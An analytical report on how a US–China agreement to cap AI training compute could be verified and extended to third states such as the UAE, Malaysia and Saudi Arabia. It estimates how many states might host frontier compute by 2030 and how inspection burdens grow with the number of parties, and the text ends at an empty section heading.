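# Extending US–China verification of AI agreements to other states

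## What the United States and China have agreed, and what verification would involve

Verification is how one state gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. The term comes from arms control, where inspectors have counted missiles and tanks since the Cold War, and researchers have recently asked whether something similar could work for artificial intelligence. They usually have in mind a cap on the scale of AI training that the United States and China would both accept, with each checking the other's compliance. No such limit exists between the two countries. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and a principle about military decisions. A limit on training would go much further, so any account of how it would apply to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom or India depends on Washington and Beijing first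 wanting one.

### Why a limit would count arithmetic

A company trains a large AI model by adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit the training data, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, usually over weeks or months. Researchers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale reached so far.

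Governments might prefer to limit what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, but tests of ability are still immature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) instead uses the size of the training run as a proxy, while acknowledging that size is only sometimes a guide to risk. A large practical advantage of this approach is that big training runs need hardware that very few firms can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need; three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory; and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. A hundred thousand chips are also much harder to move across a border than algorithms and data, which can be carried on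 a memory stick.

Under a FLOP threshold, the parties choose an amount of training compute and either forbid runs above it or require a licence for them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a threshold for outright prohibition. Those four thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

That spread in thresholds matters for enforcement. Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a common unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days, and 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in about twelve days. Real runs get well below peak speed, so they would take longer, perhaps by a factor of two or three. A high threshold therefore covers only very large sites, while a low one also covers sites that would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Two of the proposals cap processing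 speed as well, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. A developer that kept to the lower cap would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives inspectors time to notice.

Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the parties would also have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same dangers.

### From a declaration to a dispute

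Verification would start with each government declaring to the other where its data centres are, how many chips of each type each centre holds, and what those chips have been doing. For the last item, operators would keep a register of chip activity, a practice Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

Inspectors then have to check the declaration. They can already do part of this with simple technology, by visiting, counting the chips and installing cameras so that no chips can be removed unnoticed. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, because the operator will not want a rival to see its models or code. One method is to rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results, though Scher and Thiergart think such computers will be very difficult to arrange. Another is to limit the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips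 with fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors can confirm this without reading any code. Chips could also report on their own use, if they had hardware that a hostile state could not tamper with.

These checks aim to show that too little computing time is unexplained for a violation to have taken place. Suppose a data centre declares 20,000 H100s, and inspectors account for 95% of their time over ninety days. The missing 5% is about 2.2 million chip-hours, enough at peak speed for nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The site would pass under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP but fail by a wide margin under a limit of 10²⁴, even if its owner did nothing wrong. Ten such data centres working together could hide a run of nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

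Even a perfect check of every declared site would not reveal sites that a state left off its list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate goal, covering both hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Satellite images reveal big data centres by their cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, caught every facility in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that size. At a thousand chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. These figures also assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide a site, one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, although concealing a site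 near the upper end would be difficult. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 hidden chips could exceed even a 10²⁷ limit within a year.

Most researchers would rather track chips than search for data centers. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers can spread training across several modest sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. If the parties recorded each new chip as it left the factory, they would mostly need to search for hidden chips in the agreement's first months. That search would still be sizeable. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more work.

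Finally, the parties need a procedure for disputes. Inspectors might find 19,400 chips where the declaration lists 20,000, and the operator might say that the other 600 went back to the manufacturer for repair. The agreement must specify who can request the shipping records, how soon the other side must produce them, and what happens if it doesn't. Washington and Moscow handled such disputes through standing joint commissions under their nuclear treaties. Baker and colleagues suggest a useful rule from nuclear non-proliferation: a state that refuses to cooperate can be presumed to have broken the agreement, so it gains nothing by blocking an inspection. The AI literature otherwise contains little on disputes. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open who judges the evidence and what follows.

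The parties also have to choose who the inspectors work for. In party-on-party inspection, one treaty party sends its own officials into the other's facilities, as the United States and Russia did under New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The alternative is an inspectorate, a standing international body whose own staff inspect on behalf of all parties. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Party-on-party inspection suits two rivals because each trusts its own people, neither has to build an institution, and there is only one pair of states to organise.

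### What the two governments have agreed

Nothing the United States and China have announced includes the machinery described above. Their official talks on AI date back at least to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which went poorly. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

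The current talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the same time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that he described its aim in bilateral terms, as more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

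At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 26 September, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two sides had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

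It is unclear whether the November AI dialogue took place. The governments had announced no date for it as of 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, around the Asia-Pacific summit, but by 5 December no report had surfaced that the dialogue had been held. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the dialogue may have been postponed.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen on the principle that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen wrote eight days later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how this would work.

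None of the three provides for verification. Neither government has announced a declaration of data centres, an inspection, or a right to request one, and neither has accepted any limit on training that an inspector could check. The incident channel comes closest, since the two governments would use it to share information, but each would decide what to send. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), sees this as a strength because the two sides need only recognise shared vulnerabilities and can start without strategic trust. That seems right for a crisis line, but the channel wouldn't reassure a government that suspected the other of training in secret.

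MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay modest, with specialists regularly exchanging technical practices and neither side making its conduct depend on the other's. In their reading, the 2024 nuclear statement worked this way, since each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and said so at the same meeting. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Parallel statements need no inspectors because neither side loses much if the other is insincere, but a constraint such as a cap on training does need them, because a government that stops while its rival continues may fall behind for good.

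### Designs for two

Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries, examines how to turn a general goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, and discusses three approaches to checking it: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the mechanisms that other researchers describe, oversight-based verification would rely on inspections, audits and interviews with staff. Proof-based verification would have a developer hand over evidence that the other side can test for itself, such as a record of a training run that a verifier can partly repeat. Infrastructure-based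 verification would build checks into the data centre's chips, cables and power supply.

Shih and colleagues treat the three as complementary but warn that some are more developed than others. Baker and colleagues, who count six layers of verification, find that whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Methods that rely on chips or attached devices could probably be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress.

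The joint authorship has some value, since the two governments have not yet publicly defined an AI incident. But like most such work, the paper covers only two countries. Scher and Thiergart say their whole report can be read as an answer to how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They also write that concentrating AI chips in few places, for example through export controls, would help because fewer governments would then have to take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a wider coalition, still led by the United States and China, that would restrict training worldwide.

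The United States and China are a reasonable place to begin, because they build the strongest models and an agreement that left out either would be close to pointless. But a developer of any nationality can cross a FLOP threshold, and chips can run anywhere with enough electricity. If an American company owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates is the host state, with power over who enters the building, and the United States is the controlling state, with power over the company. A Chinese inspector who wanted to count the chips there would need the Emirates' permission to enter, but China's treaty would be only with the United States. The Emirates might also buy chips and train a model of its own, which the two-party limit would not cover. A two-party agreement therefore leaves open how to treat a third state with enough computing capacity to matter.

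## How many states host frontier AI compute, and how many may

The number of third states that matter depends on whether one counts states that host large data centres, states whose companies own chips in other countries, or states whose developers train models near the frontier. These three lists differ a good deal, and people often quote one when they mean another.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates the amount of AI compute on a country's territory from the nationality of the companies that own the data centres. This gives separate counts of host states and controlling states. A limit on training also requires a count of developers, because they decide how large a run to attempt.

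### One data centre, several states

Epoch AI keeps a public list of large AI data centres, which it builds from satellite images, permits and company statements. The website Globaia (2026) republished the list in September with the host country, chip owner and likely user of each site. The table below takes four sites from that copy and two from Epoch's directory (*OpenAI Stargate UAE* and *DayOne Nusajaya*).

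| Data centre | Power for computing | Host state | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | 58 MW | United States | Core42 (UAE) | probably G42 (UAE) |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW due December 2026 | UAE | probably G42 (UAE) | OpenAI (US) |
| Waltham Cross | 88 MW | United Kingdom | Google (US) | possibly Google DeepMind |
| Øvrebø | 42 MW | Norway | CoreWeave (US) | possibly OpenAI (US) |
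| Batam | 72 MW | Indonesia | probably Oracle (US) | unknown |
| Nusajaya, Johor | 473 MW | Malaysia | unknown | unknown |

Lake Mariner is in the United States, but its chips belong to a subsidiary of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, which rents the building from the American firm TeraWulf. A treaty that assigned each site to its owner's state would have to specify whether it meant the owner of the chips or of the building. In Abu Dhabi, G42 probably owns the chips while an American developer uses them, so a rule based on chip ownership would make the UAE both host and controlling state for a run that people would call American.

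Nusajaya is even harder to assign to a state, because its operator, DayOne, has its headquarters in Singapore and Epoch has not identified who owns the chips. Chinese firms have been in the Malaysian market since the late 2010s, when Alibaba Cloud opened a data centre there, according to The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025). If a Chinese company owned the chips at a site like this, China would be the controlling state, but a Chinese declaration of domestic sites would leave the data centre out.

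A controlling state's power over its companies extends to their foreign data centres. The US and Chinese governments can each legally demand data from their own companies wherever the companies store it, so the US government could probably obtain records from Google's data centre in Waltham Cross without asking the British government.

### Where the chips are

The most quoted national shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. China's share had been about 40% at the start of 2022, though the researchers were unsure whether that was a real peak or a result of limited data. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the data came from existing lists of supercomputers and from automated searches of news articles and press releases, with a manual check of each candidate.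 The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch anonymised and rounded the Chinese entries, and has since retired the dataset.

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) still gives the 75–15 split, with less than 5% for the EU and 5% for everyone else. It cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve, so it repeats the same data and does not independently confirm the split. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also start from Epoch's numbers, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound and leave China out of their chart of planned sites because they know too little about its plans.

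Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses a different method, combining customs records with estimates of domestic chip production. It reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for other states, compared with about 10% in the older figures. For anyone designing a two-party agreement, this is probably the most important difference between the two estimates.

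Some of that 18% may be in China, though. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The world had just over 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so China's share would be about 13%. With the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the share could be anywhere from 11% to almost 20%.

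The best source for the number of host states is still the Oxford census of cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres that a cloud company rents out. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips, spread over 33 countries. In 24 of those countries the hardware was suitable for training. The census covered nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the market, so it missed private sites, such as those Meta and SpaceXAI build for themselves. It also counted a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

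Epoch AI's list of data centres has the opposite bias. It now covers 99 sites, most of them American, with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A site normally needs about 100 MW at full size to qualify, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and about 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). In September, the 86 sites then listed held an estimated 44% of world compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

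### Who owns them, and who trains

AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is well below China's share by location. Smuggled chips, which are hard to assign to a company, may explain part of the gap.

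Whatever the exact figures, few controlling states have much capacity. The United States and China lead, followed by a handful of states with one or two companies each, including the UAE (G42), Singapore (DayOne) and France (OVHcloud). The Oxford researchers found that European providers are not significant worldwide but have a role in Europe, where governments are keen to support them.

Counting states by their frontier developers gives the shortest list. MUFG counted 104 notable language models released in 2025 from the United States, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from the United Kingdom, but "notable" is a much lower bar than "frontier". When the writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database, up to August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The estimates are rough because many developers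 no longer publish how much compute they use, but the errors would have to be very large for a third country to be at the frontier.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who could attempt a large training run. OpenAI trains and runs models in Abilene on Oracle's chips, and Anthropic does so in New Carlisle on Amazon's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Treaty verifiers would need the same information for every company that rents large amounts of compute.

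Today two states count as developers, perhaps five or six as controllers, and between a handful and 24 as hosts, depending on how much compute makes a state a host.

### What other states have built and announced

The Nusajaya site in Malaysia is probably the strongest case for including a third state, though Malaysia rarely heads the list in discussions of AI treaties. The site grew from 240 MW to an estimated 473 MW in October 2026 and holds about 584,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

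The UAE has announced far more than it has built. In May 2025 OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank presented Stargate UAE as a 1 GW project on a campus intended to reach 5 GW (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On 23 November 2026 Epoch put the project's operating capacity at zero and expected the first 200 MW in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion. These dates are extrapolated from a satellite image taken in November 2025, and a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, has been delayed by more than a year. In April 2026 Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction in the Gulf and disrupt the region's investment in AI. If the full gigawatt is built on time, the site would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, about 4% of what Globaia's copy of the list projects for all tracked sites at that date.

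The large numbers for Saudi Arabia, India and France all come from announcements. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and Nvidia said in May 2025 that they would build as much as 500 MW over five years, and in November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a further 500 MW. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion by 2030 on a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam in India. The French project, a flagship of European independence, is for 1.4 GW at Fouju, near Paris, with the first part due in 2028. Its backers are the French state bank Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which would be a co-owner.

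The United Kingdom and Japan have smaller projects nearer to completion. Google's 88 MW site at Waltham Cross has been running since September 2025. Microsoft and the British firm Nscale announced a 50 MW site at Loughton that month, with room to grow to 90 MW. SoftBank bought part of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, to open a data centre of about 150 MW there in 2026.

The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It gave no power figure, but a Melbourne site on Epoch's list needs 41 MW for 18,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At that rate, a gigafactory would need roughly 220 MW and hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the first phase in Abu Dhabi. *Compute Forecast*, a scenario by Europe 2031, puts Europe's share of world compute at about 5% today. In the scenario, that share reaches 15%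 by 2031 if governments change course, with most of the new capacity arriving in the last two years.

Rankings that count planned sites along with running ones overstate the compute of countries that have announced more than they have built, most of all the Gulf states. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), which ranks countries using 746 clusters from Epoch's older dataset, appears to do this.

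### How fast the numbers are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its electrical capacity every ten months. It also finds that new capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki, reports that training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010.

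Growth at that pace would soon be limited by the supply of chips. If the largest run of 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP, four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring the largest run to about 2.6 × 10²⁹. Finishing such a run in 100 days, with chips working at 40% of peak speed, would take about 74 million H100-equivalents. Globaia's copy of Epoch's list projects 64 million by January 2030 across all tracked sites. That projection omits sites where construction hasn't started, so the run isn't impossible, but it would need an implausible share of the world's chips. The largest runs will probably grow more slowly by the end of the decade, which would give third states a chance to catch up.

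Capital and electricity also limit how many states can host frontier AI compute. The tracked sites have cost about $500 billion so far, in 2025 dollars, and would cost $1.35 trillion by 2030. Their power for computing would rise from 13 GW in September 2026 to nearly 36 GW. The International Energy Agency expects data centres of all kinds to use 945 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

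A host state mostly has to supply land, power and permits, because foreign companies often bring the chips and the money, whereas a frontier developer has to pay for compute every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Few companies outside the United States and China could raise that much, so the number of host states will probably grow much faster than the number of states with a frontier developer.

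### Why the threshold matters so much

A treaty could set its threshold as a fixed number of FLOP or as a fraction of the largest run so far. A fixed threshold covers more developers every year, even if nobody new reaches the frontier, because the same run keeps getting cheaper. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. That would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which a university consortium or a mid-sized company could afford. More than 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, according to the wiki.

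In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶, with the number of new models above each threshold rising every year. They also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast for it was steady at 14 to 16 models a year.

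The relative threshold might keep the number of states down under an ordinary domestic regulation, but it has a flaw under a two-party limit, which the forecast didn't need to consider. If the United States and China agreed to cap training, the largest permitted run would stop growing, and so would a threshold set at one-tenth of that run. Chips would keep getting cheaper in Riyadh and Mumbai, so the better the two parties kept their agreement, the faster other states would come within its scope.

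Better algorithms would also increase the number of potential hosts. According to the wiki, training efficiency doubles every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. If the parties lowered the threshold to match, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall 64-fold in four years, to about 1.6 × 10²⁴, which some 450 H100s could reach in 100 days. Almost any state with a national research computer would then be a potential host, and counting states would be pointless. The parties would more likely accept that a limit on compute loses some of its meaning over time.

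### Low, middle and high estimates for 2030

The three estimates below count states, including the United States and China, that could host a run above the threshold or that control a company able to carry one out. They all assume that a run takes place at one site and must finish in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, which for 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 290,000 H100-equivalents. Because developers can link several smaller sites, each estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

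The low estimate is about five states, assuming a relative threshold of one-tenth of the largest site's computing capacity. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, which would put the threshold at roughly 230 MW of similar chips. The United States and China count as parties to the agreement, Malaysia already has a 230 MW site, and the UAE would have one if the Abu Dhabi site expands beyond its first phase. The fifth would be whichever of Saudi Arabia, India or France finishes a gigawatt project, assuming the other two run late.

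The middle estimate is that about fifteen states will host frontier AI compute by 2030. It assumes a fixed threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and that roughly half of the announced capacity is running by then. A site with recent chips would need 150 to 250 MW to qualify. Saudi Arabia, India, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea would probably have such sites, and Germany, Canada, Australia and Indonesia might. Singapore would count as a controlling state through DayOne.

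The high estimate of about 35 states assumes a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching it takes only 29,000 H100-equivalents, or about 25 MW at the Melbourne site's power use per chip. Norway, Indonesia, Australia and the United Kingdom each already have a large enough site on Epoch's list. The natural candidates would be the 24 countries in the Oxford census with hardware for training. By 2030, most of the other nine with AI chips could join them, along with a few that the census missed.

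The middle estimate seems the most plausible, mainly because governments negotiating a cap will want it high enough to leave ordinary commercial AI alone. This estimate depends on American policy, since the US can withhold the chips that most of these sites need. If the EU joined as a single party, the middle estimate would fall by only one or two, because France and Germany are the only EU states in it, but the high estimate could fall by ten or more.

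## How the number of inspecting pairs grows

If about fifteen states host frontier AI compute by 2030, a treaty among all of them would contain 105 pairs of states, compared with one in a US–China agreement. Each state added to a US–China regime would form a new pair with every existing member. The number of pairs doesn't measure the total resources needed for inspection, because some pairs would require far more than others.

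### Counting the links

If each of a treaty's n parties wants to inspect the other n−1, there are n(n−1) one-way inspection relationships. France inspecting India and India inspecting France count separately because each needs its own team and timetable. Together they make one pair, so there are n(n−1)/2 pairs.

A hub-and-spoke arrangement needs fewer links because the outer states do not inspect one another. With the United States and China as hubs, each of the other n−2 states has a link to both, and the hubs have one link to each other, for a total of 2(n−2) + 1 = 2n−3. An inspectorate has one link to each party, so it needs n links.

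| States (n) | Pairs, n(n−1)/2 | One-way relationships, n(n−1) | Links with two hubs, 2n−3 | Links to an inspectorate, n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 13 | 8 |
| 12 | 66 | 132 | 21 | 12 |
| 30 | 435 | 870 | 57 | 30 |

Two states need one link to inspect each other directly and two if they use an inspectorate. With three states, pairwise inspection, two hubs and an inspectorate all need three links. From four states onwards, pairwise inspection needs the most links and an inspectorate the fewest. A ninth state joining a treaty of eight would add eight links under pairwise inspection, two with hubs and one with an inspectorate.

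The number of parties may grow during the life of the treaty, because a falling compute threshold would bring in more states. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the number of parties grows. If the number of host states rose from 15 to 35, the number of inspecting pairs would rise from 105 to 595.

Political scientists often use this formula to explain why governments like large treaties. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, note that 100 countries negotiating in pairs would need 4,950 negotiations. A single conference can replace all of those negotiations, but not the inspections. Eight governments that sign one treaty could still have 56 one-way inspection relationships.

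### Eight states and 220 data centres

To illustrate the effect on inspectors, suppose that the United States declares 60 data centres, China 40, and the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, India, France and Japan 20 each, for a total of 220. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any state's real capacity.

If every state visits every foreign site once a year, each site receives seven teams, for a total of 1,540 visits. A single inspectorate visiting each site once a year would make 220 visits. With the United States and China as hubs, the total is 340, because China visits the 60 American sites, the United States visits the 40 Chinese sites, and both visit the remaining 120.

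| Arrangement | Visits a year | Received by the US | Received by a 20-site state | Carried out by a 20-site state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state visits every other | 1,540 | 420 | 140 | 200 |
| US and China as hubs | 340 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One inspectorate | 220 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

A total of 1,540 visits is conceivable. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But the agency has one staff and one set of procedures, while each of the eight governments here would need its own. The UAE would have to send out about four teams a week, and the United States would receive about eight.

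One visit per site per year is also a simplification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that inspectors would have to work intensively at first, while they confirm what hardware a site contains. Afterwards they would return when the operator wanted to replace equipment, when another state demanded a check, or at random. The first year of a treaty would therefore be the hardest for inspectors, as would each new member's first year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that visits cannot provide continuous monitoring.

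### Pairs with no reason to inspect

The formula counts all pairs alike, although many states would choose not to inspect each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement signed by China and the 32 members of NATO, which would have 33 parties and 528 pairs. Both states are NATO members in 496 of those pairs. If the allies trusted one another without inspections, only the 32 pairs that include China would remain, fewer than the 63 links that two hubs would need.

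In the eight-state example, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan might well not inspect one another. That would remove six of the 28 pairs and 360 visits, leaving 1,180. If the four also pooled their findings and sent only one team to each site outside the group, the total would fall to 880. India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would make most of the remaining visits, since each would still visit 200 sites.

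Limiting the list to obvious rivals would be a mistake, though. A state may want the right to inspect a friendly state because the friendship may not last, or because that state hosts someone else's computers. Saudi Arabia might have no quarrel with the UAE and still care what an American developer is training in Abu Dhabi. Unused rights lead to no inspections, so a treaty could give every pair the right to inspect even if most are expected not to use it. But the host state would have to be ready for every state that holds the right.

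### What a pair costs

New START gives some evidence of what one inspecting pair costs. The US defence budget for 2012 included just over $8 million for the teams that carried out inspections under the treaty and escorted the Russian inspectors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation*. This was a small part of the treaty's cost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012) reproduces a Pentagon estimate of $880.5 million to $1,169 million over ten years, or around $100 million a year, for everything the Pentagon had to do under the treaty.

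If each state spent $8 million a year on each of its partners, eight states would spend $448 million in total and thirty would spend about $7 billion. The largest AI developers spend far more than $448 million a year on compute, so cost probably wouldn't be the deciding factor with eight states. This extrapolation is crude. Japan and the UAE, with 20 sites each, would need much smaller teams than the United States and China, but inspectors who understand AI hardware are expensive. Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Eight inspection services would compete with one another and with the developers for the same people.

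Governments may also save less from AI agreements than they did from nuclear arms control. The US Congressional Budget Office warned around 1990 that verification would cost more if a chemical weapons treaty included many countries. It still expected the arms treaties of the time to save more than they cost, because smaller forces could eventually cut defence spending by at least $9 billion a year. A cap on AI training would not shrink a third state's forces, so that state would pay for inspectors without a similar saving.

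The work of negotiating need not rise in proportion to the number of pairs, since governments can copy a model text. The IAEA has done this since the early 1970s, when its members agreed on a standard outline for safeguards agreements with individual states. With a model text, the UAE's second or eighth agreement would take far less work than its first, unless a state insisted on special terms.

Thompson and Verdier explain why states do insist. In their model, a founder has to offer each state enough to make joining worthwhile, and a uniform treaty has to offer every state what the most reluctant one demands. Suppose six third states would join for benefits worth 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9. A uniform treaty would have to offer each of them 9, which would cost the founder 54. Six separate deals would cost only 18 but take six negotiations. A standard offer of 3 to each of the first five and a separate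 deal with the last would cost 24 and take two negotiations. This mixture is better than the uniform treaty unless the extra negotiation costs more than 30. The founder could also leave out the last state, which would save the most money but would be a poor choice if that state owned a gigawatt of chips.

Model texts and special terms do little to reduce the burden on inspected sites. An American data centre that receives one Chinese team a year under a two-party limit would receive seven foreign teams a year under the eight-state treaty. Each visit takes up escorts' time, may interrupt work, and gives another government a chance to learn something. If every visit carried a 1% chance of revealing a valuable secret, the United States could expect about four leaks a year from the 420 visits it would receive, compared with fewer than one from the 60 under the two-party limit.

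Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that inspectors remember what they see, whereas people on both sides can examine a computer program beforehand and confirm that it passes on only the agreed result. Until such programs are good enough, states can limit what inspectors are able to see. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. Inspecting only the largest clusters would reduce the number of sites, and so the number of visits under any arrangement, but each remaining site would still receive seven teams.

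An inspectorate would reduce the number of visitors but wouldn't settle who learns what. Its staff would come from many countries, and a host government might trust them less than it trusts inspectors from a known rival, whom it has years of practice escorting. Harack and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for international institutions in general, which must show members enough of their work to be trusted without leaking confidential information.

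### When inspectors disagree

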